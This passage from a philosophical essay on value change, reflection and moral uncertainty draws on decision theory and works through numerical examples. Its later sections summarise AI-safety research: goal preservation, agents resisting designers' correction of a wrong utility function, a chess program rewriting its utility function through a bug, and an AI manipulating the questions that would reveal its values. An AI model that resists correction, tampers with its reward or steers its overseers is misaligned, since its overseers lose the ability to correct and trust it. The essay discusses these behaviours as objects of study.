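Some evidence suggests that shoppers behave like this. Houlding describes a study by Erdem and Keane of laundry detergent purchases by 3,000 American households over three years. A model in which shoppers sometimes try unfamiliar brands to inform later purchases did better than one in which they always buy what currently seems best. The difference was small, though, and detergent is a cheap product that people buy many times.

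Adaptive utility handles the nurse's week of noise easily. If she knows that her moods are equally likely whatever the job is worth, Bayes's theorem leaves her rating at 10. More generally, her updated rating is the option's expected worth given her evidence. This satisfies the stronger condition from the previous section, and Good's theorem applies because θ is another unknown fact. But she has to know how reliable her impressions are, and there has to be a true θ for them to be about. Houlding assumes that a person's true preferences stay fixed and that she cannot choose them, so only her beliefs about them change.

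This assumption limits what the theory can explain. Cyert and DeGroot thought adaptive utility might explain fashions in consumer goods and the Allais paradox, a common pattern of choices between lotteries that no fixed utility function fits. Houlding accepts adaptive utility as a theory of how people should choose but doubts both explanations. The theory could explain the paradox only if people learned about their tastes merely from being offered two lotteries. He thinks fashions more likely come from changes in people's tastes than from people discovering what their tastes are.

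### Aversion to trying new things

People sometimes avoid an unfamiliar option even when they know what they would get. Houlding calls this "trial aversion", to distinguish it from risk aversion, which concerns uncertain outcomes. The woman at lunch knows that she will get a banana if she chooses one, but not how much she will like it.

He illustrates the idea with three equally likely states of mind, numbered 1 to 3. She prefers apples in the first, likes both fruits equally in the second, and prefers bananas in the third. An apple is always worth 1, and the worth of a banana can depend on θ in different ways:

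| Worth of a banana | θ = 1 | θ = 2 | θ = 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| θ − 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 + ln(θ/2) | 0.31 | 1 | 1.41 | 0.90 |
| 1 + e^θ − e² | −3.67 | 1 | 13.70 | 3.68 |

The average state of mind is 2, and in every row a banana is worth 1 at that state. Houlding calls an agent trial averse if the option's average worth is lower than its worth at the average state of mind, as in the middle row. In *Adaptive utility and trial aversion*, Houlding and Coolen (2011) describe this as an aversion to options whose resulting utility is highly uncertain.

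A trial-averse person may still have good reason to experiment. Suppose the woman in the middle row will have a second lunch, and eating one banana would show her how much she likes them. Trying the banana first is then worth 0.90 + (1 + 1 + 1.41)/3, or about 2.04, compared with 2 for eating two apples. Houlding also doubts that people are generally trial averse, since they often order dishes they have never tasted.

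A problem with the definition is that it depends on how one numbers the states of mind, which, unlike money, have no natural units. If the woman in the middle row numbered her states by how much she would enjoy a banana in each, the average state would be 0.90, a banana would be worth 0.90 in that state, and she would no longer count as trial averse, even though her preferences would be the same. Her expected utility already includes the chance that she will dislike the banana, so trial aversion gives her no further reason to avoid it.

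### What counts as evidence about one's values

To use Bayes's theorem, an agent must know how likely each experience would be under each candidate utility function. One proposal is that the relevant experience is felt reward, such as pleasure, disgust or dread. On this view, a feeling is evidence of a value rather than a value itself, much as a thermometer reading is evidence of the temperature. This fits how people say they thought they wanted something until they got it.

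If feelings are evidence, a person can sometimes explain them away. Suppose the nurse works a trial evening on the new ward and comes home miserable. Beforehand, she gave a probability of 0.3 to the job not suiting her. If she was well rested, she might expect to be miserable with probability 0.8 if the job did not suit her and 0.2 if it did. Her misery then raises the probability that the job does not suit her from 0.3 to 0.24/(0.24 + 0.14), or about 0.63. But if she had slept for only three hours, she might expect to be miserable with probability 0.9 if the job did not suit her and 0.8 if it did. The same feeling then raises the probability only to 0.27/(0.27 + 0.56), or about 0.33, because lack of sleep would probably have made her miserable in any job.

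One weakness of the proposal is that a person's desires may shift with experience without converging on anything, in which case there are no underlying values for the feelings to be evidence of. Rewards can also create the values they are supposed to reveal. If colleagues praise the nurse for every night shift, she may come to care about their praise, which would change her values rather than reveal them. She also has no independent way to check her probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, because she can compare a feeling about her values only with her other feelings and judgements.

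### How this differs from dividing acts more finely

London and Mohseni contrast their own approach with Cyert and DeGroot's adaptive utility, which they describe as inference about an unknown parameter. In adaptive utility, the options stay the same while the agent learns which utility function is correct. The nurse might learn how much the evenings matter to her, but she would still choose between taking the job and staying put.

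Refinement changes the options themselves. If the job as a whole is worth 10 to her, she might find that day shifts are worth 13 and night shifts 7. She can then choose days and gain 3, even if she always knew how much the evenings matter to her.

Adaptive utility requires more at the start, because the agent's candidate utility functions must include the true one. If the nurse has never considered that the time of day might matter, none of her candidates will distinguish between day and night shifts, and evidence cannot add one that does. London and Mohseni's agent does not need a list of candidates, but it also has no model of how likely each rating is given the option's true value, so it cannot correct for noise as an adaptive agent can.

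### What the answer to a moral question is worth

A person can also be unsure which moral theory is correct. Suppose a donor must choose between two grants and gives a probability of 0.7 to one theory and 0.3 to another.

| | First theory (0.7) | Second theory (0.3) | Expected worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant A | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Grant B | 4 | 30 | 11.8 |

If she chooses now, she should choose B, which is worth 11.8. If she could find out which theory is correct before choosing, she would choose A under the first and B under the second, for an average of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 30, or 16. Finding out is therefore worth up to 4.2 to her. The gain comes entirely from the 70 per cent chance that the first theory is correct, in which case she would switch from B to A and do better by 6.

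MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, propose this way of valuing moral information, by which they mean any argument, experience or intuition that should change a person's confidence in a fundamental moral claim. In their main example, the leader of a foundation can spend $10 million on malaria nets or on campaigns to free hens from cages. She thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that a cage-free year for one hen is worth a hundredth of a healthy year of human life, and a 99 per cent chance that it is worth nothing. The nets have an expected value of 100,000 healthy years and the campaigns 38,000, so she should currently fund the nets. If she learned that the hens do matter, she would switch and gain the equivalent of 3.7 million healthy years. Since she gives this a 1 per cent chance, finding out whether they matter has an expected value of 37,000 healthy years. The nets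 buy a healthy year for $100, so she should pay up to $3.7 million to find out.

No amount of study would make her certain, so MacAskill and colleagues also consider an imperfect source. If the weight of philosophical argument is right 90 per cent of the time, consulting it is worth about $2.3 million. At 75 per cent, it is worth about $300,000. Below about 73 per cent, it is worth nothing, because even an argument in favour of the hens would leave her funding the nets. So a person who starts out nearly certain of one view should pay for moral reflection only if she thinks it fairly reliable, even when a great deal is at stake.

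Postponing the choice does not avoid the problem. As Riedener (2015) notes in *Maximising Expected Value Under Axiological Uncertainty*, waiting in order to do moral philosophy is itself a decision made under uncertainty.

### Comparing units across utility functions

The donor's calculation has a serious problem, because both her choice and the value of reflecting depend on an arbitrary choice of units. Multiplying a utility function by a positive number does not change any choice it recommends, just as switching from metres to feet does not change which of two people is taller. The second theory's values could therefore equally well be written as 10/3 for A and 10 for B. With those numbers, A has an expected worth of 8 and B only 5.8, so the donor should choose A. Settling the question first yields an expected worth of 10, so the answer is worth 2 instead of 4.2.

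If she multiplies the second theory's values by s, she should choose A when s is below 0.7 and B when it is above. The value of the answer is the smaller of 4.2 and 6s. Adding a constant to all of a theory's values makes no difference, so she needs to compare only the sizes of the two theories' units.

If she could learn which theory is correct, with certainty and without giving anything up, she could follow it without knowing how its units relate to the other's. She needs to compare the units only if she must choose before getting an answer, if the answer is unreliable, or if she has to decide how much to give up for it.

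Such comparisons can greatly change how much it is worth to find out which view is right. In another example from MacAskill and colleagues, a student called Sophie can become a lawyer and help her family, or work for a charity and save a hundred strangers. She is 95 per cent confident that a benefit to her family matters a hundred times as much as the same benefit to strangers, and 5 per cent confident that the two matter equally. Assuming that a benefit to her family has the same value on both views, they conclude that she should be willing to spend a little over sixteen years of a forty-year career finding out the answer for certain. If one instead assumes that a benefit to a stranger has the same value on both views, the values on the second view shrink to a hundredth of their size, and the answer is worth less than four months of her career.

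Boutilier (2003) calls the average across candidate utility functions "expected expected utility" and examines when it leads to sensible decisions. Houlding explains that Boutilier's solution requires every candidate function to have the same best and worst outcomes. One can then set the best to 1 and the worst to 0 in every function. This does not work for the donor if the two grants are her only outcomes, because the theories rank them in opposite orders. Houlding adds that even when the candidates agree on the best and worst outcomes, one may not want to assume that the difference between them is equally large in every function.

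His own method is to compare outcomes paired with states of mind. The donor would compare receiving A in a world where the first theory is true with a gamble. With probability p, the gamble gives her B in a world where the second theory is true, and otherwise it gives her B in a world where the first is true. If she is indifferent when p is 6/26, or about 23 per cent, her answer fits the original numbers. With the smaller units, A under the first theory and B under the second would be equally good, so she would be indifferent only when p is 1. But nobody can actually offer her this gamble, since she does not get to choose which theory is true. Houlding admits that a person who could answer all such questions would already know her preferences, which would remove much of the reason for using adaptive utility.

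The donor cannot work out the units from her own choices either. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001), in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, study people who value keeping their options open. Under certain axioms, such a person acts as if she had beliefs about her own possible future preferences. But a change in the units can offset a change in the probabilities. A donor who gave each theory a probability of 0.5 and multiplied the second theory's values by 3/7 would make the same choices as the original donor, including how much of either grant to give up to keep both options open.

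Riedener proves that one option is better than another, given one's uncertainty about value, exactly when it has the higher expected value across theories. He assumes that the overall ranking satisfies the standard axioms of expected utility and a Pareto condition, which is roughly that an option ranks higher overall if it ranks higher on every theory. This is a strong argument for averaging, but it does not determine which units the donor should use. She would satisfy the axioms with either set of numbers, although one leads her to choose A and the other B.

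Riedener argues that people can generally compare theories, but that some plausible theories may not be precisely comparable, and he extends his theorem to allow for this. Imprecise comparisons can still be useful. If the donor is sure only that s lies between 1/3 and 1, she cannot tell which grant is better, but she knows that the answer is worth at least 2 on the first theory's scale. She therefore has good reason to give up 1 unit on that scale to get it.

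MacAskill and colleagues recommend variance voting for theories that measure value in units nobody can compare. This method rescales the theories so that their values have the same variance across the options. With only two grants, the difference in value between the grants becomes equally large on both theories, so the donor should follow the more probable theory and choose A. The answer is then worth 1.8. Variance voting gives her a definite choice, but only by assuming that equally much is at stake on both theories.

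### Values with no agreed exchange rate

So far the donor has assigned probabilities to the competing theories. She may instead be sure that several things matter but not know how to trade them off. The philosopher Isaac Levi developed a procedure for such cases in 1990. According to London and Mohseni's summary, Levi said a person might lack an exchange rate either because she has not had time to work one out or because there may not be one. They add that some moral theories forbid exchange rates. Kantians, for example, hold that putting a price on people violates their dignity.

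Levi's procedure considers every possible weighting of the values and admits any option that is best on at least one of them. Suppose the donor cares about how much suffering a grant relieves and how fairly it treats people. She now has three grants:

| | Relief | Fairness |
|---|---|---|
| Grant A | 8 | 4 |
| Grant B | 3 | 7 |
| Grant C | 5 | 5 |

If w is the weight on fairness and 1 − w the weight on relief, A scores 8 − 4w and B scores 3 + 4w. A is best when w is below 5/8 and B is best when w is above it, so Levi's procedure admits both. C scores 5 whatever the weight, and the better of A and B always scores at least 5.5, so the procedure rejects C even though neither A nor B beats it on both values.

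When several options remain, the person applies a further value to choose between them. The donor might prefer the grant whose lower score is higher, and so choose A. C would have done even better by this standard, but the first step had already ruled it out. London and Mohseni note that choices made this way need not match any single utility function.

### When refinement removes a dilemma

London and Mohseni suggest another way to deal with such conflicts, which is to divide one of the options. Suppose the donor is now choosing only between A and B, and realises that she could run A either through clinics or through village committees. She might discover either of the following:

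| | Clinics: relief, fairness | Committees: relief, fairness | Is the dilemma resolved? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First possible result | 7, 0 | 9, 8 | Yes: committees beat B on both values |
| Second possible result | 6, 3 | 10, 5 | No: B is still fairer |

In both cases, the two versions average 8 for relief and 4 for fairness, as the refinement reflection principle requires when the versions count equally. In the first case, she can choose the committees without deciding how much fairness matters. In the second, she has found a better version of A but still has to weigh it against B.

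Their Theorem 9 gives conditions under which refinement can resolve a dilemma in this way. In their terms, an act "multi-value dominates" others if it is at least as good as all of them on every value and strictly better on at least one. In the theorem, an agent has two acts, each better on a different one of two values, and is unsure how good the refined versions of one of them will be. If the support of the agent's probability distribution, roughly the results it does not rule out, contains an open set of results in which a refined act dominates, then refinement has a positive probability of revealing a dominating act.

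This conclusion is very close to the assumption. By definition, any open set inside the support of a distribution has positive probability. So the theorem mostly shows that if the agent already gives some probability to finding a dominating act, then by its own estimate it might find one. It does not show that such acts are common or how likely the agent is to find one, and the probability could be one in a million. London and Mohseni acknowledge that refinement is "not guaranteed" to reveal a dominating act.

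They call the assumption mild because it fails only if the agent is certain that no refined act could dominate, which they argue would require precise knowledge of how its values divide under refinement. But an agent can sometimes be certain of this while knowing very little. If the nurse values her free evenings and every version of the new job would take at least one a week, no version can dominate staying put. She can see this without thinking about day shifts, night shifts or any other differences between the versions. Many hard choices are like this, because the values compete for the same time or money.

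London and Mohseni's main theorem gives the donor a better reason to pause. If A is currently best on a fixed weighting, dividing A has positive expected value as long as its versions might differ in worth on that weighting. If B is currently best, she can still choose B afterwards, so dividing A for free cannot lower her expected score. If the two results in the table are equally likely, the expected score of her best option rises from 8 to 9.5 with all the weight on relief, from 7 to 7.5 with all the weight on fairness, and from 6 to 8 with equal weights. Every weighting therefore supports a free pause, even though the dilemma will remain half the time. But these scores are the donor's later ratings, so the gains are real only if she has reason to trust those ratings.

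## Arguments about whose values should judge the result

The nurse's ratings could change during reflection even if no mood, fallacy or other error distorts them. She might reflect clearly and end up with basic commitments she did not hold before. The value of reflecting would then depend on whether one measures it by her utility function before or after she reflects.

If a nurse took a pill that made her content with very little, she would give up nursing, sit at home most days and enjoy it. If she refused it, she would keep her values and carry on with work she cares about.

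| | Life without the pill | Life with the pill |
|---|---|---|
| By her present values | 6 | 2 |
| By the values the pill would give her | 4 | 9 |

She should refuse by her present values, since 6 is more than 2. If she judges each life by the values she would have while living it, she compares 6 with 9 and takes the pill. If she mixes the two approaches and gives weight w to her later values, the life with the pill scores 2(1 − w) + 9w, or 2 + 7w. Refusing still scores 6, because her values would not change. She should take the pill if w is above 4/7, or about 57 per cent. This assumes that a 9 from her later self means as much as a 9 from her present self, which raises the same problem of units that arose for moral theories.

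The refinement reflection principle would rule out this pill, because she expects it to raise her rating of the idle life from 2 to 9. But suppose a less predictable pill would leave her rating of the working life at 6 and change her rating of the idle life to either 9 or −5, with equal chance. Her average rating of the idle life would still be 2, as the principle requires. She would choose the idle life half the time. By her later ratings, her choices would be worth 7.5 on average, 1.5 more than without the pill. By her present ratings, they would be worth only 4 on average, 2 less than without it.

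### The case for present values

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argued that advanced AI systems of any design will have certain tendencies unless someone deliberately counteracts them. One is to preserve their goals. An agent is more likely to achieve a goal if its future self still works towards it, so losing the goal is usually a setback when judged by that goal. The nurse can reason in the same way. She wants her patients looked after, and if she took the pill, one fewer person would want that. Omohundro also expected such systems to clarify their goals and express them as utility functions. An agent can do both only if clarifying its goals does not change them.

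Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, turned the argument into a set of theorems. In one of their models, the agent chooses at each step both an action in the world and the utility function it will use next. They compare three kinds of agent:

| Agent | Utility function that judges the future | Does it foresee how a change will affect its later actions? | Result |
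|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one it will have then | It makes no difference | It adopts a function that rates everything as perfect |
| Ignorant | Its current one | No | It is indifferent to changes and may damage itself |
| Realistic | Its current one | Yes | It makes only harmless changes |

"Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents" illustrates hedonistic behaviour with a chess program that finds a bug in its text interface. The bug lets the program replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. Utilities in the model lie between 0 and 1, and the agent discounts each later step by a factor γ, so the highest possible total is 1/(1 − γ), or 10 when γ is 0.9. A hedonistic program judges the future by the utility function it will have then, so it can get this total without winning another game. A realistic program judges the future by its current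 utility function, and would leave the bug alone because it foresees that its later self would play badly.

The proof for realistic agents works one step at a time. Suppose a new policy would act worse than the agent's present one after some possible observation, as judged by the agent's current utility function. Keeping the present policy would then score higher, so the agent would not adopt the new one. The same reasoning applies at every later step. Bill Hibbard had shown earlier that at least one optimal policy does not modify itself. Everitt and colleagues show that every optimal policy of a realistic agent continues to act well by the original utility function.

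"Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents" concludes that self-modification is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates its effects and judges them by its current utility function. But "harmless" here means harmless by the agent's original utility function, which the paper assumes captures what the agent's designers want. By its own later utility function, the hedonistic chess program has done as well as possible. The paper calls agents that meet the condition "realistic", and says it is "nearly tautological" that they do well by the original utility function. The theorem therefore shows how an agent that judges by its present values will behave, but doesn't give it a reason to judge that way.

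### Changes that later look like corrections

One objection is that this rule also protects mistakes. Everitt and colleagues note that if designers give a realistic agent the wrong utility function, the agent will resist their attempts to correct it. If the agent learns values by letting its utility function change, it will have an incentive to turn itself into an agent that no longer learns.

People face the same difficulty. *Premise one* (Ammann, 2023) describes Anna, who ate meat until she changed her mind about the moral status of animals and became a vegetarian. Suppose she used to rate a meal with meat at 7 and one without at 5. By those ratings, hearing the argument that converted her would lose her 2 points at every meal, so she should have avoided it. She now thinks the argument corrected a mistake. A rule based only on her earlier ratings would reject the argument for the same reason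 it would reject a pill that made her a vegetarian.

A defender of present values can reply that those values may include a wish to change. *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew 2018) describes Giang, who values seriousness in everything but would like to value frivolity slightly more. He expects to become more like his friend Gail if he spends more time with her, so his present values give him a reason to see her.

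Anna had no particular wish to care about animals, but she may still have wanted her moral views to be right. If so, she could treat the argument as evidence about which utility function she should have. This would explain why she should listen to the argument but refuse the pill, which would change her mind without giving her any evidence. But it assumes that moral views can be right. If they can't, she can't use accuracy to tell a correction from any other change in her values.

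### Sharing the decision among one's selves

Pettigrew came to the problem after years of wondering whether to adopt a child. As a parent, he might value time with friends less and time with the child more, so he had to decide which values should count. He answers by treating himself as a "corporate entity" made up of his selves at different times. His present self acts as its chief executive and must consider the others.

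Pettigrew recommends choosing the act with the highest value of

Σₛ P(s) Σᵢ αᵢ Uᵢ(s).

Here P(s) is the present self's probability that the act will lead to state s, Uᵢ is the utility function of self i in that state, and the weights αᵢ add up to 1. The mixed score for the pill is a simple case with two selves.

The rule averages utilities but uses only the present self's probabilities. Pettigrew defends this difference by considering what members of a group could complain about. They all want true beliefs, so they can't complain if the person deciding for them takes their opinions into account and then uses her own best estimate of the facts, but they could complain if she considered only her own desires.

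The rule also gives a reason to reject a common justification for a choice, "I'll be glad I did it". If the nurse took the pill, she would then rate her idle life at 9 and her old life at 4, so she would be glad she took it. If she refused, she would rate her working life at 6 and the idle one at 2, so she would be glad she refused. Being glad afterwards therefore supports both choices. Pettigrew argues that she should compare the ratings her later self would give the life she actually gets in each case, here 9 and 6, and never the two numbers in the bottom row of the table.

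He illustrates this with a cafeteria that serves pills as a starter. Pill A makes a diner love lemon sorbet and love chocolate ice cream even more. Pill B makes her hate both, but chocolate slightly less. She can have pill A followed by sorbet, or pill B followed by chocolate. The first option is clearly better, even though she will wish she had chocolate instead of sorbet.

People's later approval is also a poor test of a nudge, a small change in how a choice is presented that is meant to influence the choice. They may approve only because the nudge changed their values. L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein raised this objection in 2019, and Pettigrew discusses it in a later paper.

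The choice then depends on the weights. Pettigrew suggests giving more weight to past selves whose sacrifices one has benefited from, to selves who share one's memories and beliefs, and to selves with similar values. The nurse has little in common with the person the pill would create. If she gives that person a weight of 0.3, the pill scores 4.1 and she refuses it. But Anna the meat-eater would also give less weight to Anna the vegetarian, for the same reason. Weighting by similarity makes large changes harder to justify, whether or not they are improvements.

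Pettigrew also worries that a weighted average can rank options differently when they are described in more detail. In his example, a man considering whether to adopt a girl, Sophie, rates adopting her at 2 and not adopting at 1. He would give the same ratings in five and ten years, so the average favours adopting. The man then considers separately whether Sophie will be an introvert or an extrovert, and expects his ratings of these outcomes to shift as he gets to know her. If his present self and his two future selves get equal weight, adopting scores 0 under this description, so he should not adopt.

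This would be serious for anyone who refines options before choosing, but the reversal depends on an odd feature of the probabilities. In some branches of the example, he will become certain that Sophie is an extrovert, yet he now gives her an even chance of being an introvert in those branches. If he trusted his later beliefs, as the conditional form of Reflection requires, adopting would score 2 under either description. Pettigrew proposes describing the options in enough detail to include everything that any of the chooser's selves will ever care about. Someone who has not yet refined her options can't do that, because she doesn't know which details those are.

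### Values that one cannot rate in advance

The example gave the nurse the 9 in her table, but the philosopher L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that people often cannot supply such a number for themselves. Some experiences teach a person what something is like, which she could not have learned any other way, and also change what she cares about. Having a child may be one. Paul compares the choice to an offer to become a vampire. Friends who have accepted say that they love it and that no human could understand, but they are judging by the values they have as vampires.

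Other people's reports might fill the gap. If eight in ten similar people rate their new lives at 9 and the rest at 1, the nurse can expect 7.4. Paul objects that choosing by such figures means letting strangers' experiences replace one's own point of view. She suggests asking instead whether one wants to discover the new life and the preferences that come with it. Relying on reports has another problem. Everyone who takes the contentment pill would report a 9, but the nurse would still have to decide whether their contentment should count for her.

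In "Big Decisions" (2006), Edna Ullmann-Margalit discussed decisions that a person makes knowingly, cannot reverse, and expects will change her basic outlook. She described a man who hesitated to have children because his friends had become boring when they had theirs. He eventually had a child, became boring in the same way, and was happy. The decision went badly by his earlier values but well by his later ones. Ullmann-Margalit doubted that the usual theory of rational choice could settle such cases, because it assumes a single set of preferences for judging both lives.

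The same table could describe this father and someone who had taken a contentment pill, but few people would regard them in the same way. Agnes Callard's account of aspiration suggests a difference. As Ammann summarises it, people often pursue values that they cannot yet fully appreciate, such as a love of fine cooking. An aspirant acts on what Callard calls an "inchoate, anticipatory, and indirect grasp of some good". Someone who rates an evening of poetry at 2 but suspects that he is missing something has a reason to keep reading that his present rating does not reflect. The contentment pill would involve no such gradual improvement in understanding.

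This describes well how people learn to love music or poetry, but it gives less help to someone who wants to know in advance whether a new value is worth having. A recruit to a cult may also sense that he is missing something and find that the feeling grows as he learns more. To distinguish him from the poetry reader, we need an independent reason to think that poetry is good, or a standard for judging how each of them came to his new values.

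### What one would want after ideal reflection

Several philosophers have proposed such a standard. Richard Brandt, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), counted a desire as rational if it would survive repeated, vivid exposure to the relevant facts. Peter Railton argued in 1986 that a person's good depends on what a fully informed and clear-thinking version of her would want her actual self to want. In one of his examples, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and craves milk, not knowing that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want him to drink clear fluids instead.

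Such theories avoid choosing between the values someone happens to have before and after reflection. Anna can count her conversion as a correction if it would survive full information. The nurse can dismiss the pill, because her liking for an idle life would come from a drug rather than from learning anything.

David Sobel objected in 1994 that one person may be unable to appreciate all the lives she is supposed to compare. Part of what it is like to live in a sheltered community is not knowing other ways of life, and someone who has experienced them all no longer has that ignorance. Connie Rosati argued in 1995 that acquiring so much information could turn someone into a very different person, whose wishes need not have authority over the original person. She also pointed out that the order in which someone learns the facts can affect how she responds to them.

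The nurse's choice illustrates this last problem. Suppose she rates staying in her current job at 9. If she talks to patients on the new ward and then works through her household budget, she rates the new job at 12. If she starts with the budget, she worries about money throughout the conversations and rates it at 7. She learns the same facts either way, and further thought would change neither rating. Whether she would want the new job after full reflection therefore depends on which she does first.

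She could average them and get 9.5, which favours the job. But neither route would lead her to that rating, and the average depends on which routes she includes. Joe Carlsmith makes this point more generally in "On the Limits of Idealized Values" (2021). There are many ways to idealise a person, and they may lead to different values. She can't let her idealised self choose among these ways, because she would first have to choose which idealised self to ask. Carlsmith thinks she may at some point have to decide for herself what to value.

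The objection is weaker when every route leads to the same result. If every reasonable order left the nurse rating the job above 9, she could take it without deciding which order was best. Ideal-reflection theories therefore work best for cases like Lonnie's, where almost any informed person would reach the same conclusion.

### Agents that steer their own reflection

When different ways of reflecting lead to different values, an agent that can predict the results has a reason to use its current values to choose between them. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, illustrates this problem with an example based on a comedy sketch. An AI gives equal probability to two utility functions, one that counts cakes and one that counts deaths. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can first ask which function is correct.

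| How the AI evaluates asking | Expected utility if it asks | If it does not ask |
|---|---|---|
| It judges its later actions by its present mixture of values | 1 | 1.5 |
| It judges them by the values it will have then | 2 | 1.5 |
| It does the same, but already expects to hear "cake" | 1 | 1.5 |

If the agent does not ask, it causes three deaths and gives them half credit, for a score of 1.5. In the first row, it refuses to ask because its later self would act on a single value, while it still judges by the mixture. Judging by its later values solves that problem only if it cannot predict the answer. In the last row, it avoids asking because the answer "cake" would leave it with credit for only one cake. If it could make three cakes or cause one death, it would be eager to ask and would even give something up to hear "cake".

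An agent like this might also influence the answer. Armstrong mentions leading questions, choosing whom to ask, and waiting until people are tired. The nurse could do much the same by discussing the job only with the friend who has always told her to leave.

To prevent this, Armstrong first considers a condition he calls "conservation of expected ethics". No action may change the average probability that the agent expects to give to any utility function. He then shows that this is not enough. Suppose the AI can make three of one thing or one of the other, without knowing which is easier, and will learn this before it acts. It also expects that, if it asks, a reliable source will tell it that the harder thing is the right one. By symmetry, the average probability of each utility function stays at one half. Yet asking is worth 1 and not asking is worth 1.5, so it still avoids the question.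 The condition must also hold given any fact h:

E[P(C(u) | h, a)] = P(C(u) | h),

where C(u) means that u is the correct utility function and a is any action. The refinement reflection principle leaves a similar gap.

Armstrong says he does not know how to build an agent that meets the stronger condition, which may also be too strict. So he offers a way to make an agent indifferent to changes in its values. When its utility function changes, the agent subtracts the utility it expects under the new function and adds what it would have expected under the old one. For the nurse, taking the pill would score 9 − 9 + 6, or 6, the same as refusing. She would have no reason to seek or avoid the pill, but Anna would have no reason to seek her correction either. Such an agent would also sacrifice anything its later self will care about for a very small gain now.

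### Does refinement avoid the question?

London and Mohseni try to set these problems aside by confining their results to refinement. If refinement only specifies what the agent already endorses, then judging by its present values or its later ones should give the same answer about whether it has gained. But when they contrast their approach with Levi's, they write that inquiry "can alter values themselves".

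Ammann distinguishes three kinds of change. Anna replaced one value with another. Bob, who already valued courage, came to value compassion as well, which Ammann calls development. Clara refined her existing value of honesty. She used to think it meant not knowingly saying false things, and now thinks it also rules out misleading people with true statements. Ammann counts all three as genuine value change because each person's values could have changed differently. Clara, for example, might have decided that honesty permits white lies.

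Suppose Clara has to write a reference for a colleague and rates "write an honest reference" at 5. She then realises she could mention only the colleague's strengths or include the weaknesses too.

| | Strengths only | Strengths and weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| If she concludes that honesty forbids misleading people | 2 | 8 |
| If she concludes that honesty leaves room for tact | 8 | 2 |

If the two versions count equally, the example meets both of London and Mohseni's conditions, and their theorem gives a gain of 3. Clara will end up with an option she rates at 8 whichever conclusion she reaches, but she would have rated the same option at 2 if she had reached the other conclusion. If her present idea of honesty supports both conclusions equally, each version is worth 5 by that standard, and she has gained nothing by it.

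The nurse's discovery about day shifts is different because she already minds missing school-night evenings and finds that day shifts would protect them. She would reach this conclusion regardless of the order in which she considered the facts. Ammann would call this the unfolding of a value she already had. London and Mohseni's description is right in this case. She gains by her present values as well as her later ones.

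Ammann also argues more broadly that because people have no attitude to a truly new situation, they can form one only by changing their values. People have limited minds and keep meeting situations they have never considered. London and Mohseni's agent has never considered the refined acts, so on this view nearly all refinement would be value change.

That seems too strong, because old values can apply to new options. Ammann considers a version of this objection in which someone wants a yellow box only because he thinks it contains chocolates. When he learns it is empty, he stops wanting the box but likes chocolate as much as before. She replies that one can always invent a deeper, unchanging value to explain away a change, and that such explanations predict nothing. Her criticism is fair when the supposed value is as vague as "pleasure", but it does not apply to the nurse, who could have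 said before looking at any rota that she wanted her school nights free. Clara could not have said in advance whether tact should take priority over honesty, so her gain depends on a standard she adopts only by reflecting.

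## Models of the cost of reflection and when to stop

The nurse's week of reflection takes evenings she could have spent with her children, and the hospital may give the job to someone else. Most of the examples so far have ignored these losses. Even if she trusts her later ratings and is happy to be judged by them, she still has to decide when to stop reflecting.

### Refining until the next step costs too much

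In Theorem 7, London and Mohseni consider this problem for an agent that can refine its options repeatedly, at a cost of c each time. They assume "vanishing returns", which means that the expected gain shrinks with each refinement and approaches zero. The agent should then refine as long as the next expected gain is at least c, and should not start if the first is below c.

Suppose the expected gains are 8, 4, 2 and 1, and each refinement costs 1.5.

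| Refinement | Expected gain | Gain minus cost | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 8 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Second | 4 | 2.5 | 9 |
| Third | 2 | 0.5 | 9.5 |
| Fourth | 1 | −0.5 | 9 |

The agent should refine three times, for a net gain of 9.5. The proof works because each refinement gains less than the one before. Once a step is not worth its cost, no later step will be, so the agent has no reason to continue.

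The rule can fail badly when insight comes late. If the gains are 1, 1 and 10 and each step costs 2, an agent that looks only one step ahead never starts, although taking all three steps would net 6. This does not contradict the theorem, which assumes that gains shrink, but reflection often seems to follow this pattern. The nurse might spend one evening on her household budget and another on the rotas, and learn little from either. On the third evening she might put them together and see that she could afford to work only during school hours. To allow for this, she would have to compare the total gain from any number of further evenings with their total cost, and foresee that the third might be valuable.

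The theorem also assumes that the gains are fixed in advance, but she may learn on one evening whether another is worthwhile. Suppose the first evening gains 1 and costs 2, and during it she also learns whether a second evening, at the same cost, would gain 6 or nothing. The two outcomes are equally likely. Committing to both evenings has an expected net gain of 1 + 3 − 4 = 0. Starting with one and continuing only if the second would gain 6 has an expected net gain of 1 − 2 + ½ × (6 − 2) = 1.

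Shrinking gains don't show that she is getting closer to the truth. In the week of noise, her rating of each version of the job was effectively a coin toss between 14 and 6. She expects her best option to score 12.75 with two versions to rate, 13.38 with three, and 13.69 with four. The apparent gains are 2.75, 0.63 and 0.31, which shrink as the theorem requires. If the effort of each step subtracted 0.5, she would stop at three versions. The true value of her choice would then average 9.88, or 8.88 after subtracting 1 for the effort, whereas accepting at once would have given her 10.

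### Learning the options before thinking about them

*A Unique Costly Contemplation Representation* (Ergin and Sarver, 2010) models a person who is unsure of her tastes and can learn about them only through costly thinking. In the paper's example, a coin toss decides whether she will eat at a seafood restaurant, which serves tuna and salmon, or at a steak restaurant, which serves filet mignon and ribeye. She can choose her dish after the toss, or say beforehand what she would order at each restaurant.

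Suppose picking a dish without thinking is worth 5 to her at either restaurant. Thinking about the two dishes at one restaurant would raise this to 6.5, but the effort subtracts 1. If she waits for the toss, she thinks about the dishes she can have and ends up with 5.5. If she has to plan beforehand, thinking about the fish helps only if the coin sends her to the seafood restaurant, so it adds 0.75 on average, which is less than the effort subtracts. The same is true of the steaks, so she picks without thinking and gets 5. Ergin and Sarver call her preference for waiting "aversion to contingent planning".

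In their model, the value of a menu A is

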